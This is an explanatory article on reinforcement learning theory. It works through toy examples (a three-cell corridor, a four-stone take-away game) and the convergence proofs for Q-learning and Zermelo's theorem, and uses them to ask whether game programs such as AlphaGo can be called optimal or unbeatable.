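# Do reinforcement learning's optimality guarantees hold in practice? Convergence theorems, trained policies and the test of Go

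## What does it mean for a policy to be optimal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Without being shown the right answers, the program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Researchers have trained programs to play backgammon, poker, chess and Go this way. The most famous result came in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts had thought such play was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's textbook on reinforcement learning in games, *Learning to Play* (2020).

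For some reinforcement learning algorithms, mathematicians have proved that the program's behaviour approaches the best possible behaviour as training continues forever. To judge whether these proofs and AlphaGo's record show that a program trained this way plays perfectly, so that nobody can beat it, we first need to know what "best possible" means. This is easiest to see in a task small enough to work out by hand.

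### A corridor with three cells

Suppose three cells sit in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a door at the right-hand end of cell 3. An *agent*, the decision-maker, starts in cell 1. The cell it stands in is the *state*. In every state it has two *actions*, left and right, and each normally moves it one cell. Going left in cell 1 leaves it where it is, because there is a wall, and going right in cell 3 takes it through the door and ends the task. Going through the door gives a *reward* of 1, and every other move gives 0. The task is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same cell always has the same result.

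The agent's goal is a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so if γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as an immediate one.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Suppose the policy is "always go right". From cell 3 the agent collects 1 immediately, so the value is 1. From cell 2 it collects 1 on the second move, so the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From cell 1 the value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that tosses a coin to choose each move also reaches the door eventually, but it takes longer on average,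 so its values for cells 1, 2 and 3 are lower, at about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. No policy does better than always going right, because the door gives its reward only once and no route to it is shorter.

It also helps to attach a number to each action. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and then following a given policy. When the later play is optimal, the usual symbol is Q*, and V* stands for the value of a state under optimal play. For the corridor the complete list is short:

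| Cell | Q* of going left | Q* of going right | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

For instance, going left in cell 3 takes one move and puts the agent in cell 2, where the best it can then get is 0.9, so the value of going left is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Anyone who has this table can play optimally without planning, by picking the action with the larger number in each row.

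### The general definition

The corridor is an example of a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Plaat defines an MDP by five components: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, the reward for each transition, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

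In a finite MDP at least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy from every state at once. That is an *optimal policy*. There may be several, but they all share the same values, and these satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) )

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ a possible next state, P its probability and R the reward. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states according to their probabilities. In the corridor, each action leads to only one state, so the sum has a single term. The value of going left in cell 1 should be 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which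 matches the table.

The equation defines Q* even though Q* appears on both sides, because for a finite MDP with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies it in every state. The coin-tosser's values fail in cell 2, which has a value of 0.52 even though a step right leads to a cell worth 0.74, and 0.9 × 0.74 is about 0.67. A mismatch like this also shows where a policy can improve.

Chess and Go can be described in the same way, with positions as states and moves as actions. Plaat sets the discount factor to 1, since a win on move 200 is as good as a win on move 50, and gives a reward only at the end: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. He notes in a footnote that both games have rules against endless repetition, such as the ko rule in Go. Applying them requires some of the game's history, so the board position alone is not a Markov state. The remedy is to include the relevant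 history in the state, which greatly increases the number of states. Such rules are also useful to the theory. In the corridor, with γ = 1 and no limit on wandering, every Q* equals 1, because the agent can always walk to the door later and still receive the full reward. An agent choosing among those tied actions could then bump into the wall forever and collect nothing.

### Optimal for what?

"Optimal" in this sense means the highest expected return, in the specified task, for the specified reward. Each part of that phrase matters.

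Which policy is optimal depends on the reward and the discount. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 0.1 every time the agent bumps into the wall in cell 1. Bumping for ever is now worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, while walking to the door is still worth 0.81, so the optimal policy from cell 1 is to stay and bump. If the designer wanted the agent to leave, the mistake is in the reward, and better learning would only make the agent bump more reliably. With the same rewards and γ = 0.5, bumping for ever is worth 0.2 and leaving is worth 0.25, so the optimal policy is to leave.

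"Expected" means averaged over chance. If the floor were slippery and one move in five left the agent where it stood, the value of cell 3 would drop from 1 to about 0.98. An optimal policy could then do worse in a single run than a bad policy that got lucky, as can also happen in backgammon and poker. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, which is partly why they are good test cases.

An optimal policy must also be best from *every* state. An agent that always starts in cell 2 and goes right in cells 2 and 3 scores 0.9 every time, the maximum from that start, even if its policy is to go left in cell 1. Ordinary trials will never reveal this flaw because the agent never visits cell 1, but if it started there, it would stay there forever. A policy can therefore score highly from the states it usually encounters without being optimal, and in a board game those states depend partly on the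 opponent.

### Tables and formulas

Someone who knows the corridor can fill in its table by reasoning backwards from the door, but a learning algorithm usually lacks that knowledge. *Q-learning*, one of the best-known such algorithms, starts with arbitrary entries, such as all zeros. After each move, it shifts the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the reward just received and the current entries for the next state. The first time the agent goes through the door, only the entry for "right in cell 3" rises. On a later trip, the entry for "right in cell 2" rises because cell 3 now has a higher entry, and after that the entry for "right in cell 1" rises too. *Convergence* means that the entries approach Q* as the number of updates grows without bound.

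This works only if the agent tries different actions. If every entry starts at zero and the agent moves left when entries tie, an agent that always picks the highest entry will bump into the wall for ever, and its table will never change. The usual fix is to act at random some of the time, for example on one move in ten.

A *tabular* method stores a separate number for each state and action. The corridor needs six numbers. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes about 10¹⁷² arrangements (many of them illegal). No computer can hold a table of that size, so programs for large games use *function approximation*, which computes values or policies from a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states.

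A straight line can approximate the values in the corridor. The formula 0.713 + 0.095 × (cell number) gives 0.808, 0.903 and 0.998, each less than 0.004 from the true value, and requires storing two numbers instead of three. No straight line can fit exactly, because the true values rise by 0.09 and then by 0.10. The error is harmless here because the cells stay in the correct order, so the agent still walks right. A larger error would do harm if it ranked a worse action above the best one.

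The formula in modern game programs is a *neural network*, which passes a description of the position through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training changes the weights slightly to move the output closer to a target. Because all positions share the same weights, adjusting them for one position also changes the output for others. This is how the network can evaluate a position that was not in its training data, giving it what Plaat describes as "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class".

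### From the theorem to the unbeatable program

The tempting argument can now be set out in three steps:

1. The algorithm provably converges to an optimal policy.
2. Engineers trained this program by reinforcement learning.
3. So nobody can beat this program.

The opening premise is well supported. Plaat writes that when algorithms such as Q-learning "sample the state/action pairs often enough", they "are proven to converge to the correct values". "Often enough" must mean without limit. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) state this condition in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* for a relative of Q-learning that handles games. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone),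 assuming that "each state is visited infinitely often". They add that the tabular approach does not scale to a game as large as Diplomacy, and describe a successor that uses a neural network instead of a table.

The convergence guarantee applies to a procedure that never stops, but the trained program is a set of weights saved after a finite run. The definition of an optimal policy also doesn't include an opponent. An MDP has one decision-maker and a fixed environment, whereas the claim that nobody can beat a program covers every possible opponent.

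Some researchers have said that self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself, closes that last gap in principle. Bakhtin and colleagues write that any finite two-player zero-sum game "can be solved via self-play given sufficient compute and memory". They say that sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium at which, in a balanced game, a player will not lose on average whatever the opponent does, and they attribute self-play's success in chess and Go to this fact. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium when the game is zero-sum and both players see everything. It adds that outside that class, self-play can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit.

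These statements describe what happens with enough computation, and none of them shows that a particular program is optimal. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim. They expect extensive self-play in games like Go and chess to reach "superhuman intelligence given enough compute and model capacity". This is weaker because a superhuman program only has to play better than people, while an optimal policy must do at least as well as every other possible policy. A program can beat every human champion in ordinary games and still have its own version of cell 1, a position where it goes the wrong way but which its usual opponents never reach.

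## Is an optimal player unbeatable?

In a game, the opponent wants the opposite result and can look for weaknesses, so an optimal policy has to hold up against every way the opponent might play. Such policies exist for games like chess and Go. A player who follows one makes no mistakes but can still lose if they start on the losing side, so "unbeatable" has a slightly weaker meaning here than in everyday use.

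The result covers two-player games that are finite (every game ends within some fixed number of moves), deterministic and zero-sum. The players must also have perfect information (both see everything that has happened), and only one may move at a time. As before, a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

### A pile of four stones

Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The easy way to solve the game is *backward induction*, which works from the end to the beginning.

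If the pile is empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, taking one leaves two and taking two leaves one, and the opponent wins either way. With four left, the player to move can win by taking one, which leaves the opponent with three.

| Stones left | Result for the player to move | Winning move |
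|---|---|---|
| 0 | loss | none |
| 1 | win | take 1 |
| 2 | win | take 2 |
| 3 | loss | none |
| 4 | win | take 1 |

The first player can always win by taking one stone and then, whatever the second player takes, removing the rest.

### Why every such game has a value

The same reasoning works for any game of this kind. Call the players White and Black, and measure results from White's side. Give each finished position its result as its value v. Then work backwards through the other positions:

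- if White is to move, v(s) = max v(s′)
- if Black is to move, v(s) = min v(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the positions reachable from s in one legal move. This is the Bellman optimality equation with a discount factor of 1 and a reward only at the end of the game, except that a minimum replaces the maximum on Black's turns.

From any position s, White has a policy that scores at least v(s) against every opponent, and Black has a policy that holds White to at most v(s). The proof is by induction on n, the largest number of moves the game can still last from s.

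If n = 0, the game is over and the result is v(s). Now suppose the claim holds for every position with fewer than n moves left, and take a position s with n moves left and White to move. White can move to the successor with the highest value, which is v(s), and then follow the policy that secures that value from there. Whatever White plays, the new position is worth at most v(s), and Black has a policy that holds White to the new position's value. If Black is to move in s, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. By induction, the claim holds for the full game from its starting position.

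The *game value* is the value of the starting position. It is unique because White can guarantee at least this much and Black can stop White from getting more. *Perfect play* means never making a move that worsens the position's value for the player making it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) calls such a move in chess a blunder. Every unfinished position has at least one move that isn't a blunder. In a lost position no move is a blunder, because the value is already as low as it can go.

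*On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) gives a shorter proof. Consider the statement "White has a first move such that, for every reply, White has a second move such that … White ends up ahead". Its negation is "for every first move by White, Black has a reply such that … White does not end up ahead". One of the two must be true. If the first is true, White has a winning strategy, and if the second is true, Black has a strategy that never loses. Repeating the argument with the roles exchanged leaves three possible cases: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both have what Amir and Evstigneev call an "unbeatable" strategy, one that does at least as well as the opponent whatever the opponent does. In the first two cases, the losing side has no unbeatable strategy.

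### Who proved it

Textbooks usually call this result Zermelo's theorem, after a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and many add that he used backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper into English and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo wanted to know what makes a position winning and how many moves the win can take. He allowed endless games and counted them as draws. He argued that a forced win never needs more moves than there are positions, because if a position came up twice, White could have won sooner by playing the first time as White did the second time.

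In 1927 Dénes König pointed out that this argument has a gap, because Black might not answer the same way both times. Zermelo replied with a repaired proof, which König included in his own paper. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, identifies another gap, which matters more here. Zermelo assumed without proof the core of the theorem, which is that if White can't be sure of surviving a given number of moves, Black can force a win within that number.

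Zermelo had the idea, but the proof is better credited to László Kalmár, whose paper of 1928–29 covered even games with infinitely many possible moves. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), credit him with what seems to be the first rigorous statement and proof. Backward induction apparently entered game theory in 1944, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In 1953 Harold Kuhn used it to construct equilibria for sequential games in general, as *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) recounts.

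### A perfect player can lose, but only with one colour

Against a perfect player, an opponent can do no better than perfect play would have done from the opponent's side. If the game value is a draw, the opponent can draw but never win. If the value is a win for Black, a perfect White can lose, but only if Black never makes a move that gives up the win, because White will never let Black regain it.

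In Go, White receives *komi*, points that make up for Black moving first, commonly 7.5. The difference between the two sides' points on the board is a whole number, so the half point rules out a tie. Under perfect play, the same colour therefore always wins and the other always loses. Nobody has proved which colour wins on the full 19×19 board.

The advantage of colour disappears if the players play two games and swap colours in between. Let v be the game value for Black, so that White's is −v. A perfect player scores at least v with Black and at least −v with White:

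total for the perfect player ≥ v + (−v) = 0

The opponent's total is the negative of this, so it is at most 0, and no opponent can outscore a perfect player over the pair of games. In Go with a komi of 7.5, the opponent can win at most one game of the pair, or 50 games out of 100 if each player plays each colour 50 times.

The argument also gives a stricter test. A perfect player can lose only with the colour that loses when both sides play perfectly, so all its losses must come with the same colour. Suppose a program plays 100 games from the normal starting position, under fixed rules and komi, and wins 98 but loses one as Black and one as White. It isn't perfect, because in one of those two losses perfect play would have guaranteed it at least a draw. We can conclude this without knowing the game value or finding the bad move.

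A program's games against itself can also show that it doesn't play optimally. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues apply this idea to programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). When these programs play themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others. With optimal play, either the same colour would win every game or every game would be a draw.

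### The best reply to a weak opponent

A player who knows how a particular opponent behaves may do better than by playing perfectly. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. People use "optimal" for both perfect play and a best response, although these are different goals.

Suppose the second player in the four-stone game always takes one stone. If the first player takes one, leaving three, the opponent takes one and the first player wins by taking the last two. If the first player takes two instead, the opponent takes one and the first player wins by taking the last stone. Both opening moves win every time against this opponent, so a best response can start with either. But taking two first loses immediately to a player who replies by taking the other two.

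Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent task, and that the best response is the optimal policy for that task. By the convergence theorems, Q-learning against the opponent who always takes one stone would therefore converge to a value of 1 for both opening moves. Those estimates would be exactly right for the task, but the resulting player could still open by taking two stones and lose to a beginner.

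In a game with draws, a best response can also win more often than a perfect player does. Suppose White can either force a draw immediately or set a trap that leaves Black two replies, one that wins for Black and one that loses. The game value is 0, because a perfect Black would find the winning reply, so a perfect White takes the draw. But against a Black who falls for the trap 80% of the time, setting it scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game, compared with 0 for taking the draw. If Black then learns the right reply, White loses every game in which it sets the trap.

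In Go with a half-point komi, perfect play from the winning side already wins every game, so a best response can't win more often, although it may win sooner or by more points. A best response can gain more from the losing side. Every move from that side counts as perfect because none changes the value, but some moves make it harder for a fallible opponent to keep the win. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar choice between two drawing moves in chess, where a player may prefer the one that leaves the opponent with the harder position. Chess writers call this "speculative play", and a perfect player can do it too because it doesn't give up any value.

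A perfect player therefore needn't come top of a tournament. A reader commenting on *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, argued that maximising an Elo rating, which ranks chess players by their results, requires inducing mistakes in imperfect opponents as well as playing without error. The post estimates that perfect play in chess would rate no higher than about 3,500 or 3,600, assuming that slightly randomised versions of the best programs of 2017 could score at least 10–15% against any strategy. That assumption is a conjecture, but it is compatible with the theorem, since even a perfect player can't force a win in a game that is drawn with best play.

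### Measuring how far a player can be beaten

*Exploitability* measures how much a policy gives up against its worst possible opponent. For a player in a given seat (moving first or second), it is

exploitability = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is the game value for that seat, π is the player's policy, b(π) is the best response to it, and v(π, b(π)) is the player's expected result when the two meet. A policy with zero exploitability secures the game value against everyone.

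Suppose a player of the four-stone game tosses a coin to choose between taking one stone and two whenever both are possible. When it moves first, it takes two stones half the time, and the opponent wins by taking the other two. The other half of the time it takes one stone, and the opponent's best reply is to take one as well, leaving two. The coin-tosser then has an even chance of taking both and winning; otherwise it takes one and the opponent takes the last. It therefore wins a quarter of the games in which it moves first, for an expected result of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. When it moves second, it always loses to a best response, as even a perfect player would.

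| Seat | Game value | Coin-tosser's result against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Definitions vary slightly. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses the formula above for a single strategy. Timbers and colleagues average over the two seats, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). Averaging is practical because the two game values add up to zero and cancel, so nobody has to know them. The result is half the player's total loss over a colour-swapped pair of games against its worst opponents, which for the coin-tosser is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

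Exploitability is a harsh measure because a best response finds a program's weakness every time, however rare it is in ordinary games. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one weakness that clever play can reach is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. If a program plays without randomness and the game has no draws, its average exploitability can only be 0 or 1, so it shows whether the program can be beaten but not how hard that would be. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty separately, for instance by how much training another program needs to learn to exploit the first.

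Calculating exploitability exactly is also out of reach for games as large as Go, because it takes a search through the whole game.

### Perfect from the start, or from everywhere

A policy with zero exploitability can still make mistakes like the wrong turn in cell 1 of the corridor. In the four-stone game, a second player who always takes one stone has zero exploitability in that seat, because the second player loses to a best response anyway. But if the first player blunders and leaves two stones, this player takes one and loses a game it could have won by taking both. Backward induction gives a stronger result, a policy that is right in every position, including those that arise only after a mistake. Game theorists call a pair of such policies a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965.

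The same distinction appears in what it means to solve a game. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, describes three levels, which go back to Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*:

- *Ultra-weakly solved*: the value of the starting position is known, but perhaps not how to achieve it.
- *Weakly solved*: there is also a policy for each side that secures this value from the start, using a reasonable amount of computing.
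- *Strongly solved*: the outcome is known for every position that can arise.

Without the condition about reasonable computing, backward induction would count as a solution to chess and Go today, since it would work if someone could wait long enough. Takizawa's solution of Othello is a weak one. The game is a draw, and his program never loses from the starting position. That is enough to guarantee the result over a colour-swapped pair of games, because the guarantee needs only each side's value from the start. Perfect play from any position would require a stronger solution.

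### Repetition in Go

The induction proof requires every game to end. A game of Go can continue forever under some rules, because captures empty points where stones can be played again. The basic ko rule stops a player from immediately retaking a single stone in a way that recreates the previous position, but longer cycles are still possible. Some rule sets add a *superko* rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. There are finitely many arrangements of stones, and two passes in a row end the game, so under superko every game must end and the theorem applies.

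Superko also shows why the state in Go has to include the game's history. Two games can reach the same arrangement of stones with the same player to move, but the move that player needs may be illegal in just one of them because it would recreate an earlier position. The same arrangement can therefore be winning for that player in one game and losing in the other.

Kalmár considered games in which each position includes its full history. He showed that if the rules depend only on the current position, a player who can force a win using the history can also force one without it. Superko breaks this condition because it makes the legal moves depend on earlier positions. Timbers and colleagues train their Go program on the current board or a stack of recent ones, as is common. That input is usually enough, but it isn't always the full state that the theorem requires.

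Other rules deal with repetition differently. Amir and Evstigneev make chess finite by treating the third occurrence of a position as an automatic draw, whereas in tournament play a player has to claim the draw. Some Go rules void a game that falls into a long cycle. Under those rules, there is a third possible outcome even with a komi of 7.5, so it no longer follows that one colour must win.

### Dice and hidden information

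Backward induction still works in games with dice but no hidden information, such as backgammon. The value of a position before a roll is the average of the values after each possible roll, so the value of the game becomes an expected result.

Hidden information can make the best policy a *mixed strategy*, one that chooses actions at random with set probabilities. In Matching Pennies, which Apt and Simon use as an example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player has to choose openly, the second picks the other side and wins, so the value for the first player is −1. If both choose in secret, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who guesses it, but tossing a fair coin gives an expected result of 0 against any opponent. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value,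 measured as an expected result, if players may randomise.

Playing safe can mean winning less in this game. Against a second player who chooses heads 70% of the time, a first player who tosses a coin still averages 0, while one who always chooses heads averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Always choosing heads is the best response, but an opponent who notices can switch to tails and win every time.

In games like these, a perfect player is unbeatable only on average over the long run. The colour-swap calculation still holds for expected scores, but it can take thousands of games to tell an imperfect player from an unlucky one, whereas in Go two losses can be enough to show that a player is imperfect.

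## What do the convergence theorems prove?

The argument that a program is unbeatable starts from the claim that its algorithm provably converges to an optimal policy. The best-known convergence proof is for Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis. The proof assumes a table of values, an environment that doesn't change, and unlimited experience.

### The update rule and the theorem

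Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, b) )

The maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The expression in the last bracket is the *target*, and the *step size* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards it. The target includes the table's current estimate for s′. Updating one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*.

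Take the three-cell corridor again, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, every entry starting at zero, and an agent that always goes right. After each of its first four trips to the door, the entries are:

| Trip | Right in cell 1 | Right in cell 2 | Right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Q* | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

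On the second trip, for example, the target for going right in cell 2 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry moves halfway there from zero, to 0.225. With more trips, these three entries get as close to Q* as we like. But the entries for going left stay at zero because the agent never goes left, so the table as a whole doesn't converge to Q*, even though the agent happens to behave optimally.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its Q* value with probability 1 under these conditions:

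- The task is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

"With probability 1" allows for exceptions only in the sense that a fair coin could land heads forever.

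### What each condition does

A program can keep a table of values only if there are finitely many states and actions. The separate entries matter because updating one doesn't change the others. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly if the program represents the values in some other way, as any program that uses a neural network does.

The Markov property ensures that each table entry has a single correct value. Suppose the corridor's door opens only if the agent has already bumped into the wall in cell 1. Going right in cell 3 then earns 1 on some visits and nothing on others, but the table has only one entry for it, so no number there would be right every time. The remedy, as with repetition in Go, is to include the relevant history in the state, here by recording whether the agent has bumped into the wall.

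If rewards are bounded, a single extreme reward cannot make a table entry arbitrarily inaccurate. Board games meet this condition because every result lies between −1 and 1.

Watkins and Dayan call the requirement of infinitely many tries the most important condition. They concede that it is strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer tries when outcomes are random. Suppose one lever always pays 0.4, while another pays either 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second pays more on average, but its first ten pulls have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all paying nothing. More pulls make such bad luck less likely, but no finite number rules it out. In a deterministic task, one try shows an action's immediate result, though Q-learning still needs repeated updates to carry values back from later states.

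The condition on step sizes balances two dangers. If the steps shrink too fast, the agent never forgets its initial guess. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the weight left on the first entry is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

Half of the initial guess therefore remains, however much the agent learns. These step sizes add up to only about 0.64, so they fail the condition that the sum be infinite.

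If the steps don't shrink, random rewards keep changing the entry. Suppose the corridor's door pays 2 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 1. The correct entry for going right in cell 3 is still 1. With a constant step size of 0.5, the latest payment always has half the weight, so the entry is at least 1 after every payment of 2 and at most 1 after every payment of 0, and it never settles. The requirement that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum rules this out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64. In the original corridor, which has no randomness, a constant step size does no harm.

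An agent can meet all of these conditions without behaving well while it learns, even if it chooses every move at random. The theorem proves that the table converges, and the optimal policy comes from reading the table afterwards.

### Why the errors shrink

Watkins and Dayan prove the theorem with an imaginary card game. Each card records one of the agent's experiences, and the game's optimal values are exactly those in the agent's current table. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real task, so these values approach Q*.

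Two other proofs, both published in 1994, show more directly why Q-learning converges. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) and *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993 memo version) connect Q-learning to *stochastic approximation*, the study of how to solve equations from noisy measurements. This field goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

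**The largest error shrinks.** Suppose first that the agent knows all the rewards and probabilities. It can then replace every entry of its table Q by the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Mathematicians call this operation the *Bellman operator*, and TQ is the resulting table. Let e be the largest error anywhere in Q, meaning the largest distance between an entry and its Q* value. Since Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, the rewards cancel when we subtract it from TQ:

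TQ(s, a) − Q*(s, a) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( max Q(s′, b) − max Q*(s′, b) )

If no entry is wrong by more than e, the highest entry in a state differs from the highest true value by at most e. Averaging over the possible next states can't make the difference larger. So every error in TQ is at most γ × e.

In the corridor, a table of zeros has a largest error of 1, in the entry for going right in cell 3. Applying the operator repeatedly to the whole table reduces the largest error to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. A fourth application makes every entry exact, which is faster than the bound guarantees. This procedure is *value iteration*, and Jaakkola and colleagues describe Q-learning as a "stochastic form" of it.

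**Each sample is right on average.** Q-learning doesn't know the probabilities. It sees one next state at a time and uses that state's highest entry in place of the average over all possible next states. Because the environment picks the next state with the correct probabilities, the target equals TQ(s, a) plus noise that averages zero. The update then becomes

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × ( TQ(s, a) − old Q(s, a) ) + α × noise

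*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses the same split. One part moves the entry towards a better value, and the other adds random noise.

**Averaging removes the noise.** With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the entry for the door that pays 2 or 0 is the average of all payments so far. Its typical error is 1/√n after n payments, or 0.01 after 10,000. Tsitsiklis uses a more general result, that the noise averages out for any step sizes that meet the two conditions.

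**The errors fall in stages.** The remaining difficulty is that the targets move while the agent is averaging, because they depend on other entries that are also changing. Tsitsiklis first shows that the entries stay bounded, then tightens the bound on their errors at each stage. If γ = 0.9 and every error is below 1 from some moment on, every noiseless target is within 0.9 of Q*. As updates continue, the weight of the old entries and the accumulated noise fade away, so eventually every error stays below, say, 0.95. Repeating the argument brings the errors below 0.95², and after 90 stages they are below 0.01.

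Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the old entries lose their influence, and because their squares have a finite sum, the noise shrinks to zero. A stage ends only when the agent has updated every entry often enough. The argument proves that each stage ends but doesn't bound how many moves that takes.

Tsitsiklis also pointed out that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly fixes in advance which table entries the agent will update and when. In practice, an agent usually uses its current table to choose its actions, which determine the entries it updates. His version of the theorem allows this, provided the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also allows unbounded rewards if their variance is finite.

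### Tasks without a discount

In chess and Go the discount factor is 1, so the largest error may not shrink at every step. Watkins and Dayan sketch how to extend their proof to undiscounted tasks that always end, and the two later proofs also cover these tasks.

It is easy to see why the values converge when a task ends within a fixed number of moves. The target for a final move is just the reward and contains no estimate, so the entries for final moves converge first. The targets for the moves before them then settle, so those entries converge next, and so on back to the first move, as in backward induction. Go under superko against one fixed opponent is such a task. Self-play needs a separate argument, because the opponent changes as the program learns.

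The corridor without discounting is not such a task, since the agent can bump into the wall forever. Tsitsiklis covers some tasks with policies that never finish, but only if each such policy accumulates an infinite penalty from at least one starting state and the table's entries stay bounded. Bumping into the wall carries no penalty, so the corridor fails the first condition. A small penalty for each move would make the total for endless bumping infinite.

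### A machine-checked proof

Researchers have made mistakes in convergence proofs. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives two examples. An erratum to a peer-reviewed paper on a different algorithm declared one of its major results entirely wrong, and the second edition of a standard textbook repaired a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore wrote a proof of Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

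This is the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1. *CertRL* (2020) had proved convergence for value iteration and a related method, which use known probabilities and so have no noise to remove. *TorchLean* (2026) includes a Lean proof that the Bellman operator shrinks the largest error.

Zhang's theorem assumes a finite MDP with γ below 1 and an agent that explores with one fixed policy. Under that policy, the agent must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other, and its visits to a pair must not be locked into a regular cycle. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof and isn't a known limit of the algorithm.

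The result is closer to practice than the older theorems in one respect, because the step size depends only on the total number of steps so far. Earlier work often kept a separate count of visits to each state-action pair, which Zhang says practitioners rarely do. But the result is narrower than Tsitsiklis's theorem, because the exploring policy can't change in response to the table. Zhang expects that removing this restriction would require major changes to the proof.

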